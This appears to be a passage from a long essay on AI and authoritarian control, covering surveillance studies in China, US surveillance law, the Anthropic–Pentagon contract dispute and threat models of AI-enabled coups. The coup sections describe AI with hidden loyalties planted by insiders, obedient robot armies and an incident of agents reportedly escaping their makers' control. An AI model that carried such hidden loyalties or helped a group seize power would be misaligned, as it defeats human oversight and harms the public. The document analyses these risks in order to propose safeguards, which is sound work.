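*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether AI helps a government control its people. It uses news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searches nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts to find the facial-recognition software that police and other security agencies bought.

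These agencies bought more software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen just before the unrest, so police were mostly reacting to it.

Finding out whether the software worked was more difficult. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Some conditions make people more likely to gather, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and police do not control the weather. The researchers asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their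 model is:

unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the number of contracts that local security agencies had accumulated by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the weather. Beraja and colleagues estimated *b*₂ at about 0.92 and *b*₃ at about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one-unit increase in expected unrest therefore raised actual unrest by 0.92 units. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69 units, a quarter less.

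Two further results fit the idea that AI replaces the labour of watching. High-resolution cameras did not reduce unrest on their own, but where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by about half. Without the software, someone still has to examine the pictures. Police departments also hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the best available evidence for step 3 of the reform-first argument, though these departments were still far from doing without officers.

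The study has weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random, so places that bought more AI might have differed in some other way that kept them calm. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities and found that AI bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies made no significant difference, and that adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result. Still, the main estimate is not very precise. In its basic version it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it meets the usual 5% standard with some further adjustments.

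A drop in local unrest is also much less than permanent control of a country. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police then traced and detained some of the protesters. So surveillance did not prevent a large protest when anger was widespread, but it probably made people more afraid to join the next one.

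Companies that won a police contract after local unrest went on to produce about 49% more software over two years, including products for ordinary commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and other governments can now buy the technology. In this industry, at least, repression and innovation helped each other. That is awkward for the founders of e/acc, who predicted that Chinese-style surveillance would fail to steer a society effectively, and for the many economists who have expected autocracies to hold back innovation.

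### Arrests instead of hospital beds

Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep the dissatisfied majority happy by paying for welfare and public services that everyone can use. This spending will not win over the determined opponents, but they will find it hard to start an uprising alone. If surveillance lets the dictator identify them, arresting them and spending less on everyone else becomes the cheaper option.

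Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached some Chinese counties before others. The first phase, which some places had completed by 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. The second added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared changes in arrests and spending in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in counties that did not.

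After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. The range comes from two statistical methods, one of which tends to overestimate the increase and the other to underestimate it. After the second phase, pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year. The average was 0.13, so the number of political prisoners nearly doubled relative to other counties. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

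Welfare spending, agricultural spending and the number of hospital beds all grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. Some researchers had hoped for the opposite, because they thought better information might help autocrats notice grievances and fix them.

These results support Drago and Laine's answer to the example of Oman, whose rulers shared their oil wealth because they feared a revolt. If surveillance makes revolt less likely, the public has less power to win hospitals, as well as rights, from its rulers. However, Xu's theory excludes governments with large incomes from natural resources, such as Oman's.

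The near doubling is also a small increase in absolute terms. An extra 0.1 arrests per county a year, across 660 counties, comes to about 66 people a year in a country of 1.4 billion. That might still matter a great deal if those 66 people would have led protests. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that the remaining ones had learned to hide, but could not tell which. The answer matters for the future because dissidents who can hide from cameras may find it harder to hide from AI that combines many kinds of data.

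Much of the Golden Shield consisted of databases and ordinary cameras, so the study shows that surveillance could change how a government treats people even before it had much AI. The difference in technology may also explain why security spending rose in Xu's data, while Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people. Databases may have given officers more suspects to pursue, whereas facial recognition may have replaced some of their work. This is a guess, because the two studies cover different years and measure different things.

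### People who stay at home

Arrest records, protest counts and databases of political prisoners miss people who are too afraid to do anything that police might notice, such as a student who decides not to sign a petition.

*The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital surveillance and surveillance by human informers made the students less willing to take part in civic life. But digital surveillance was less likely to damage their trust in other people or their belief that the government was legitimate. Xu argues that this is because cameras feel less intrusive than informers and don't leave people wondering which friend is reporting to the police.

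If this is right, AI removes both the labour cost of surveillance and one of its political drawbacks. The Stasi made East Germans suspicious of their neighbours and of the state, whereas a modern system might frighten people just as effectively without most of them giving it much thought. But students' survey answers are an imperfect guide to what they would do, and fear of a Chinese prison is weak evidence of how a Canadian would react to a camera at a demonstration.

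Surveillance can also provoke the resistance it is supposed to prevent. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a mathematical model to show how. Citizens expect a well-informed government to repress them more, and in an autocracy this can create a climate of fear. But when citizens have public information of their own, surveillance can give them an occasion to coordinate and a stronger motive to act. This fits the reform-first view's emphasis on a free press, since the same cameras might affect people differently depending on whether they can find out what their government is doing. The result is theoretical, though, and does not show how often surveillance backfires in practice.

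### The same tools in democracies

All of these studies of behaviour come from China, where the government already wants to suppress protest and faces no independent courts or competitive elections. They show that surveillance helps such a government, but not that buying the same software would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

Sania and colleagues compared AI systems in six places with different kinds of government. They used audits, purchasing notices, leaked documents and investigative journalism to trace how each system worked, from the original idea to daily use.

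| System | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras, United States | Local policing | Officers have to record a reason for each search, but many reasons are vague |
| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion and follow a patchwork of recommendations |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, and the city ended it after audits |
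| Lavender, used by Israel in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check |
| Sfera, Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Identifying "security threats" | It targets Uyghurs and uses arbitrary signs of guilt |

They found features that make abuse easier under every kind of government. The most common was that police could use data another agency had collected for an unrelated purpose. In Moscow, for instance, police used data from a metro payment system to catch protesters. They also found that a decentralised system can be as hard to control as a centralised one. Private businesses and residents' associations own many of the Flock cameras, which makes it difficult to say who is responsible when somebody misuses the data.

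That last finding is a problem for accelerationists who expect widespread ownership of the technology to bring freedom, because thousands of separate owners can still supply data to the same police officer. It is equally a problem for reformers who focus on the central government.

However, the study looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later research, so its findings don't show whether democracies are any better at preventing abuse. The enabling features can be present without being abused. The systems also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A wrongly flagged welfare claim in Amsterdam can cause real hardship, but far less than being held in a detention camp.

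The Dutch case gives some reason for optimism, because auditors found the bias and elected officials shut the system down. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) cites another Dutch system, SyRI, as a failure of democratic oversight, since it secretly scored people's risk of welfare fraud. But a Dutch court halted SyRI in 2020 for violating the right to privacy. The safeguards worked, though only after the government had already scored many people.

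Barez and colleagues are more convincing about what they call the "security exception". Democratic governments often exempt national security from rules that apply to everybody else, as the European Union does in its AI Act. An intelligence agency therefore does not have to explain its software to a judge the way a welfare office might. Governments also keep the details secret, so courts and legislators may not learn about a programme until someone leaks it.

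### What American law leaves open

The United States is a useful test of whether existing law is enough, because it has strong constitutional rights, independent courts and a very large security state. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before searching someone's home or phone. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to phone companies' records of where their customers have been, at least when the police want a week or more of them.

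But many phone apps collect similar information, and data brokers sell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress it did not think Carpenter required a warrant for data it bought. On this reading, the government needs a judge's permission to make a phone company hand over records of someone's movements, but it can buy much the same records without that permission. Carpenter did not settle whether such purchases require a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have closed this gap, but the Senate did not pass it. Intelligence agencies adopted their own rules for sensitive purchases that year. These rules offer some protection, but the officials who write them can change them.

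Foreign-intelligence law also gives the government access to some Americans' messages. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after discovering that agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general procedures every year. Agencies may not target Americans under this section, but they do collect messages between Americans and foreign targets. FBI agents can then search the collected messages for an American's name.

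A proposal to require a warrant for those searches failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Congress instead tightened the FBI's internal approvals and extended section 702 for two years, so both the power and its new limits depended on another vote in 2026.

AI makes these gaps more important. The location records that agencies buy often don't include names, but a phone that is at one house every night and at one school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house. An analyst could work this out for one phone in a few minutes, and software could do it for a million. An agency could buy the records of every phone at a lawful march and produce a list of the marchers, without asking a judge or breaking into anything.

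American law mostly regulates how the government obtains a record. It sets far fewer limits on what officials may infer by combining records they already have, because until recently they could infer little. State laws only partly make up for this. Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing of Flock data has given federal agencies a way around state restrictions on number-plate records.

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would therefore rule out less than most people might expect, which was one of the issues in a dispute that began in late 2025. None of this proves that any agency is using AI to watch Americans on a large scale.

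### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract terms already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the department had not treated these limits as a security risk and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

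In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei told the department by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

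Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

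Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that defence contractors could not do business with it, even on non-military work. He formalised the designation on 3 March. The department then cancelled its contracts and began to remove Claude from its systems.

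Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, at an early stage of the case. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation during the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital technology during the war with Iran.

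Lin gave her full decision on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after delivery, but by then it had largely dropped that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public statements. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, about the separation of powers, and stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

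On 25 September, however, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

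On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is unlawful and the other remains in force.

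### Who should decide what is lawful

The government has a reasonable argument about democracy. Voters elect a president and a Congress, and Congress decides what surveillance to allow, but nobody elected Amodei. If Anthropic may forbid a lawful use of AI because it disapproves, another company may forbid one that most voters support, such as helping an ally under attack. The owners of a few AI companies could then have more influence over defence policy than many legislators. That should concern people who worry about concentrated power, even if they agree with Anthropic this time.

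Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander does not want to discover during an operation that a contract forbids the next step. The appeals judges raised a related worry at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas pointed out that the model might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

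These are good reasons for the department to buy its AI from another company, but weaker reasons for declaring Anthropic a security risk. Every current AI model is unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot explain why the department singled out one company. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he had offered to help the department move to another supplier. A government that only wanted a more compliant supplier could have accepted.

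The designation also affects companies that were not part of the dispute. A supplier that sees a rival lose hundreds of millions of dollars in business will probably hesitate to refuse a similar request. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues similarly that contractors no longer know what might make them a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but the concern seems fair.

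The democratic argument also depends on the quality of the law. If Congress had considered AI surveillance and decided what to permit, a company that imposed stricter limits would be overriding the voters' representatives. But Congress wrote most of the relevant rules before anyone could analyse a whole population's records cheaply, so a practice may be lawful only because nobody has banned it yet. The same problem affects O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI.

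### A contract as a safeguard

For several months, then, one of the clearest barriers to using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was a clause in a commercial contract. The clause was a weak safeguard even before the department objected to it. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically and could not directly see how the department used its model. If officials had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned about it only from a leak.

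The people whom the clause protected had no say in it either. Anthropic could have dropped it for a larger contract, or new owners could have dropped it later. An American under surveillance could probably not have sued over a breach. The clause also did not apply to other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many to choose from, and an agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's permission.

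This last point complicates the argument for spreading AI widely. A supplier's refusal is effective only if the government has no good alternative, so the concentration of AI in a few companies gave Anthropic what little leverage it had. If dozens of models had been equally good, its refusal would have hardly affected the department. Widely available AI may help citizens in other ways, but it makes it much easier for a government to find a willing supplier.

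Even so, the refusal made the disagreement public, and it resembled the refusals by soldiers and officials that reform-first writers fear will disappear as machines take over their work. Without the refusal, few Americans would have known that the department wanted to remove a ban on mass surveillance from its AI contracts, or had any reason to ask what the law allowed. Two courts then examined the government's conduct. Although the president had denounced the company by name, one court ruled against the government while the dispute was still going on, which courts in an autocracy do not usually do.

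But both cases concerned the punishment of Anthropic, and the judges did not have to decide how far the government may use AI to watch its citizens. Congress could settle that question by writing a limit into law, which would bind every agency and supplier. To enforce the limit, people would still have to find out that the government had watched them. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

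## Could a small group use AI to take power?

Nobody has yet taken over a country without many people's help. A general whose soldiers refuse to move therefore has a worse problem than the Pentagon had when Anthropic refused to drop its limits, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. People who warn of an "AI-enabled coup" fear that a small group could use AI in place of the people it would otherwise need.

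### How coups succeed and fail

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. In a military coup, officers use part of the army to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office gets rid of the courts, legislators and officials who limit that office, usually over several years. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010, but such coups almost never happen in established democracies.

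Some coups have needed few troops. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explained why in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight others from their own army, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince everybody that they have already won. They capture a radio station, occupy well-known buildings and announce that the generals support them. Sometimes they call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

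Suppose a tenth of an army backs a coup and the rest prefers the government. If the rest expect the government to win, they will obey it and the coup will fail. If they expect the coup to win, each unit will stay in its barracks for fear of resisting alone, and the coup will succeed even though most of the army still prefers the government.

The same logic can defeat a coup. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President de Gaulle went on the radio to forbid soldiers to obey them, and conscripts listened on portable sets. Many conscripts refused to cooperate with the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Officials can also help defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate. When right-wing troops took Berlin in March 1920, civil servants refused to carry out the new rulers' orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and a general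 strike shut down the city. The plotters gave up after four days. Davidson mentions a slower case in Ghana, where officers who had taken power eventually handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how the country was run.

An executive coup gives people more time to object but makes it harder to tell when they should. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader who takes this route has to give supporters a plausible justification for each step, which rules out the most blatant steps.

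### Three ways to do without accomplices

Forethought's report describes three ways AI could remove the need for this cooperation. The simplest is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. During a confrontation with a rival country, a president might insist that robot soldiers must obey the commander-in-chief. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether an order is legal. A government could keep that design even after removing the operators. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the American Constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it. He also suggests that 10% of the army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

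Obedient AI in civilian offices would also help such a leader. Replacing election officials with AI that obeyed only the president would remove people who could refuse to alter a result or tell a journalist they had been asked to.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks a senior executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, particularly once AI does most of the company's research and few employees can follow what it is doing. The hidden loyalty might then pass to military systems that the company's AI helped to design, so it might be too late if an army tested those systems only when it bought them.

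Giving today's AI a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very hard, because its deceptions are crude and easy to discover. Davidson adds that a plotter could never rule out someone exposing the loyalty years later with a better test. An automated military would also have hundreds of different systems, and secretly controlling enough of them might be too difficult.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, which does not depend on any government deploying AI. A small group with far better AI than everyone else could use it to plan a political campaign, break into military computers or design weapons in secret. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a system that outperforms human experts. This estimate rests on the large assumption that AI will become as efficient with computing power as the human brain. Exclusive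 access would also make the other two dangers more likely, since a president could ask the AI how to overcome opposition in Congress to obedient robots.

AI may become skilled at planning a takeover later than it develops other abilities. Davidson expects strategic planning to lag behind coding because AI can practise programming by checking whether the program runs, while a political strategy can take years to succeed or fail and can't be rerun. He was more struck by the evidence on persuasion, including a study in which AI comments on the website Reddit did about as well as those of the most persuasive people. However, he was recalling the study from memory, and winning an online argument is very different from persuading a colonel to commit treason.

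### Power without a coup

Hadshar's wider account starts from the fact that large undertakings have needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Somebody had to persuade all of them that the work was at least acceptable. A small group with a large AI workforce could take on projects of that size without persuading so many people, whether or not it wanted to overthrow anyone.

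Hadshar expects power to become concentrated through some combination of power grabs, economic forces and interference with the public's understanding. Power grabs include the coups described above. Economic forces could make governments depend on AI companies instead of working citizens for revenue, or make one company or country richer than everyone else. Suppose a company produced 1% of the world's output, more than any company does now, and doubled its production every year while everyone else's grew by 3%. It would overtake the rest of the world combined after about seven years and produce 99% of the total after fourteen. No large company has ever grown that fast for so long, and other countries could refuse it land, materials or customers.

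Wealth from AI is already very concentrated. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, its 5,300 or so founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families. This partly reflects how little those families own, an average of under $10,000 each. The founders and employees also do not act as a single group, and share prices can fall. But a few of them could certainly afford to spend more on politics than millions of other citizens combined.

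The public's understanding of events can suffer without anyone deliberately lying. AI companies may keep their best systems secret for good commercial reasons, and events may move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. AI advisers might favour the company that made them because nobody took enough care to prevent it. A group could also run deliberate campaigns, such as a separate effort to win over each member of Congress.

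These three processes reinforce one another. In a scenario Hadshar invented, AI companies provide most of the American government's tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them. A powerful government council, which uses AI from one of the two, produces forecasts of economic collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens who consult their AI assistants, made by the same two companies, get persuasive arguments for the merger. The proposal fails, though nobody has broken a law or cancelled an election.

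Elections would also matter less if events moved much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. A four-year term would contain 40 years' worth of change. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Voters could still remove a government, but only after it had made many decisions that would be hard to undo.

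Governments could also weaken other rights in practice without changing the law. They have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI would let them use these powers fully and selectively. Suppose a tax office has enough inspectors to examine 1,000 people a year. With AI, it could examine all 200,000 members of an opposition party and find genuine mistakes in many of their returns. Party members could still meet and vote, but joining the party would expose them to an audit and possibly a fine. Sania and colleagues observe more generally that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but makes them cheaper, extends their reach and makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

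### How concentrated the industry is

A few companies dominate the market for advanced AI, but none has a large lead. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models within their own software. Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the same three companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

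AI also does a growing share of these companies' own research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and their supervision matters more for hidden loyalties than the percentage does. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

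Access to some powerful models is already exclusive. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, too dangerous to release publicly. It limited the model to its staff, a few customers and selected partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, who could use it to find and repair flaws. This was a reasonable precaution, and close to Forethought's advice that people who secure critical systems should get such capabilities first. But a private company decided whom to trust, with no public rules for making that decision.

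### Rivals, slow armies and disobedient machines

Powerful people have a lot to lose from somebody else's coup, so they would probably resist, which is a good reason to worry less about company bosses. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of the 23% chance that nonplus gives to a tiny group controlling the future. Their resistance is less reassuring about heads of government, because a president can carry out an executive coup openly and present each step as legitimate, and opponents who resist by force may look like the ones staging a coup.

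Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was perhaps 10%, though he called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a probability of about 40% each, which gives 16% when multiplied. He then wondered whether his answer should be higher, since a company and a president might each attempt a coup. The estimate shows little more than that he takes the danger seriously.

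Competition has kept AI capabilities roughly level so far and might continue to, although Cotra, like Buterin, worries that faster AI research could greatly widen a lead of a few months. Even if capabilities stayed level, competition would mainly protect against one group having exclusive access to them. Any of five equally good companies could still sell a president an army that obeys only the president. Cotra also acknowledges that close competition leaves developers less time to make their systems safe.

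Armies are often slow to adopt new technology, but war can speed them up. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how AI-assisted drone coordination in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web went from prototype to battlefield within a single campaign. India deployed an AI air-defence system, Akashteer, in 2024 before fully settling the procedures for its use. These cases show that governments will deploy military AI before the rules are ready. But these systems assist soldiers, and building a robot army that could occupy a capital would be much harder. If Singh is right about coups, however, the danger could become serious before a government had automated its whole army.

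Plotters would also need AI they could trust, because disobedient AI in charge of an army might take power from them. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed two American government bodies' websites, and treats this as a case of AI escaping its makers' control. Such incidents might lead a cautious dictator to wait for better technology. Davidson accepts that fear of losing control could restrain some companies, but he expects many to deploy AI widely whether or not they have solved the problem. Progress in making AI obedient would also remove this deterrent.

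Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step towards disaster needs its own evidence. The evidence is strong that a few companies lead the industry and moderate that armies will rush to deploy AI, but there is no direct evidence that a coup using AI would last. Hadshar adds that concentration could reduce some dangers, such as reckless competition between developers or terrorists obtaining biological weapons. But a dictatorship would be well worth preventing even if it lasted only 20 years.

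### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, with auditors able to examine a model's training data and inner workings as well as its answers. It also wants companies to share access according to what the AI can do. Most people could have AI that is good at strategy, but only a few should have AI that designs weapons, and those few should work under several government bodies. Cotra proposes a simpler rule, that a company must offer for sale any model it uses internally. This would prevent a company from keeping a secret advantage, but it would have given Mythos to attackers at the same time as to the people repairing the flaws.

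Buying from several suppliers would make hidden loyalties less useful. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. If each system independently had a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.25%. The benefit disappears if both suppliers build their systems with the same company's AI. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging American developers into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could still be safer than the present lack of rules, but that several regulated companies would be safer than either.

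Forethought proposes that military AI refuse illegal orders and that command be divided so no individual controls enough machines for a coup. Human officers might each command a small group of robots, or large operations could require several people's approval. Forethought more tentatively suggests barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and fitting them with an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

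Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a drawback of strict obedience to law. American independence was illegal under British law, and most people are glad it happened. Soldiers facing a constitutional crisis make up their own minds, but whoever programs an automated army has to decide beforehand what it will do if, say, California tries to secede. Davidson conceded that even a careful legal rule might prevent some worthwhile changes.

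The more serious worry is that the people in charge could remove all these protections. Forethought replies that a government could not remove some of them by itself, such as a supplier's terms. Removing others would harm powerful people, who would object. Many leaders might also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly tested the claim about contracts. The result is discouraging because the department cancelled the contract and punished the company. The companies' own promises are even weaker. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen notes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

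### What has to exist before deployment

Forethought's deadline for these safeguards is the moment when AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which may be hard to recognise. It is probably more practical to put each safeguard in place before the decision that would make it difficult to add later.

| Before anyone does this | These safeguards should exist |
|---|---|
| A company hands most of its AI research to AI | Independent audits, records of what the AI does, and a rule that no executive can change a model alone |
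| A company or agency keeps a much stronger model to itself | Disclosure of what the model can do, with access for outside auditors and legislators from all major parties |
| An army deploys robots that can replace soldiers | Divided command, refusal of illegal orders, several independent suppliers and an off-switch |
| A government replaces officials with AI | A ban on partisan use and oversight by people the leader cannot dismiss |

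Other measures can follow, provided these checks hold. An army with divided command can improve a poor complaints procedure later, but an army that answers to one person may never accept one. Governments can also improve testing standards, or use AI to help citizens understand a budget, after they have deployed AI for routine work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, however, that agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions are feasible only before very rapid AI progress begins.

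Under this order, a country can use AI before it finishes reforming its politics, but it needs some rules earlier than governments usually make them. Rules for AI research inside companies are the most urgent, because Anthropic's figures suggest that the handover to AI has already begun there, while armies of robots remain some way off.

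## Would linking brains to machines expose thought to the state?

One fear about brain–computer interfaces is that a ruler could use them to find out what people think and then change it. Cameras and phone records capture what people do, say and write, but they don't reveal that an official hates the regime if he never shows it. This fear differs from the one about armies of loyal robots, which would give a ruler little reason to care what the public thinks.

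### What a machine can read from a brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. An implant's electrodes sit in the brain or on its surface, close enough to pick up single neurons or small groups. A headset's electrodes sit on the scalp, where the skull blurs the signals of millions of neurons together. Similarly, a microphone outside a football ground picks up the crowd's roar after a goal but not a conversation in the stands.

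Most speech implants sit in the brain area that controls the lips, tongue and jaw. When the wearer tries to speak, software turns the pattern of the brain's electrical pulses into probabilities for each of the roughly 39 sounds of English. A language model then picks the most likely words. Researchers measure the error rate as the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person meant to say.

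University teams and the technology company Meta have reported these results:

| Method | What the person did | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, Stanford, 2023 | Tried to speak | 62 | 24% of words |
| Implant, UC San Francisco, 2023 | Tried to speak silently | 78 | 25% of words |
| Implant, UC Davis, 2024 | Tried to speak | 32 | 2.5% of words |
| Implant, Stanford, 2025 | Imagined speaking | Not comparable | 26% of words at best |
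| Room-sized magnetic scanner, Meta, 2025 | Typed | Not comparable | 32% of letters |
| Scalp electrodes, Meta, 2025 | Typed | Not comparable | 67% of letters |

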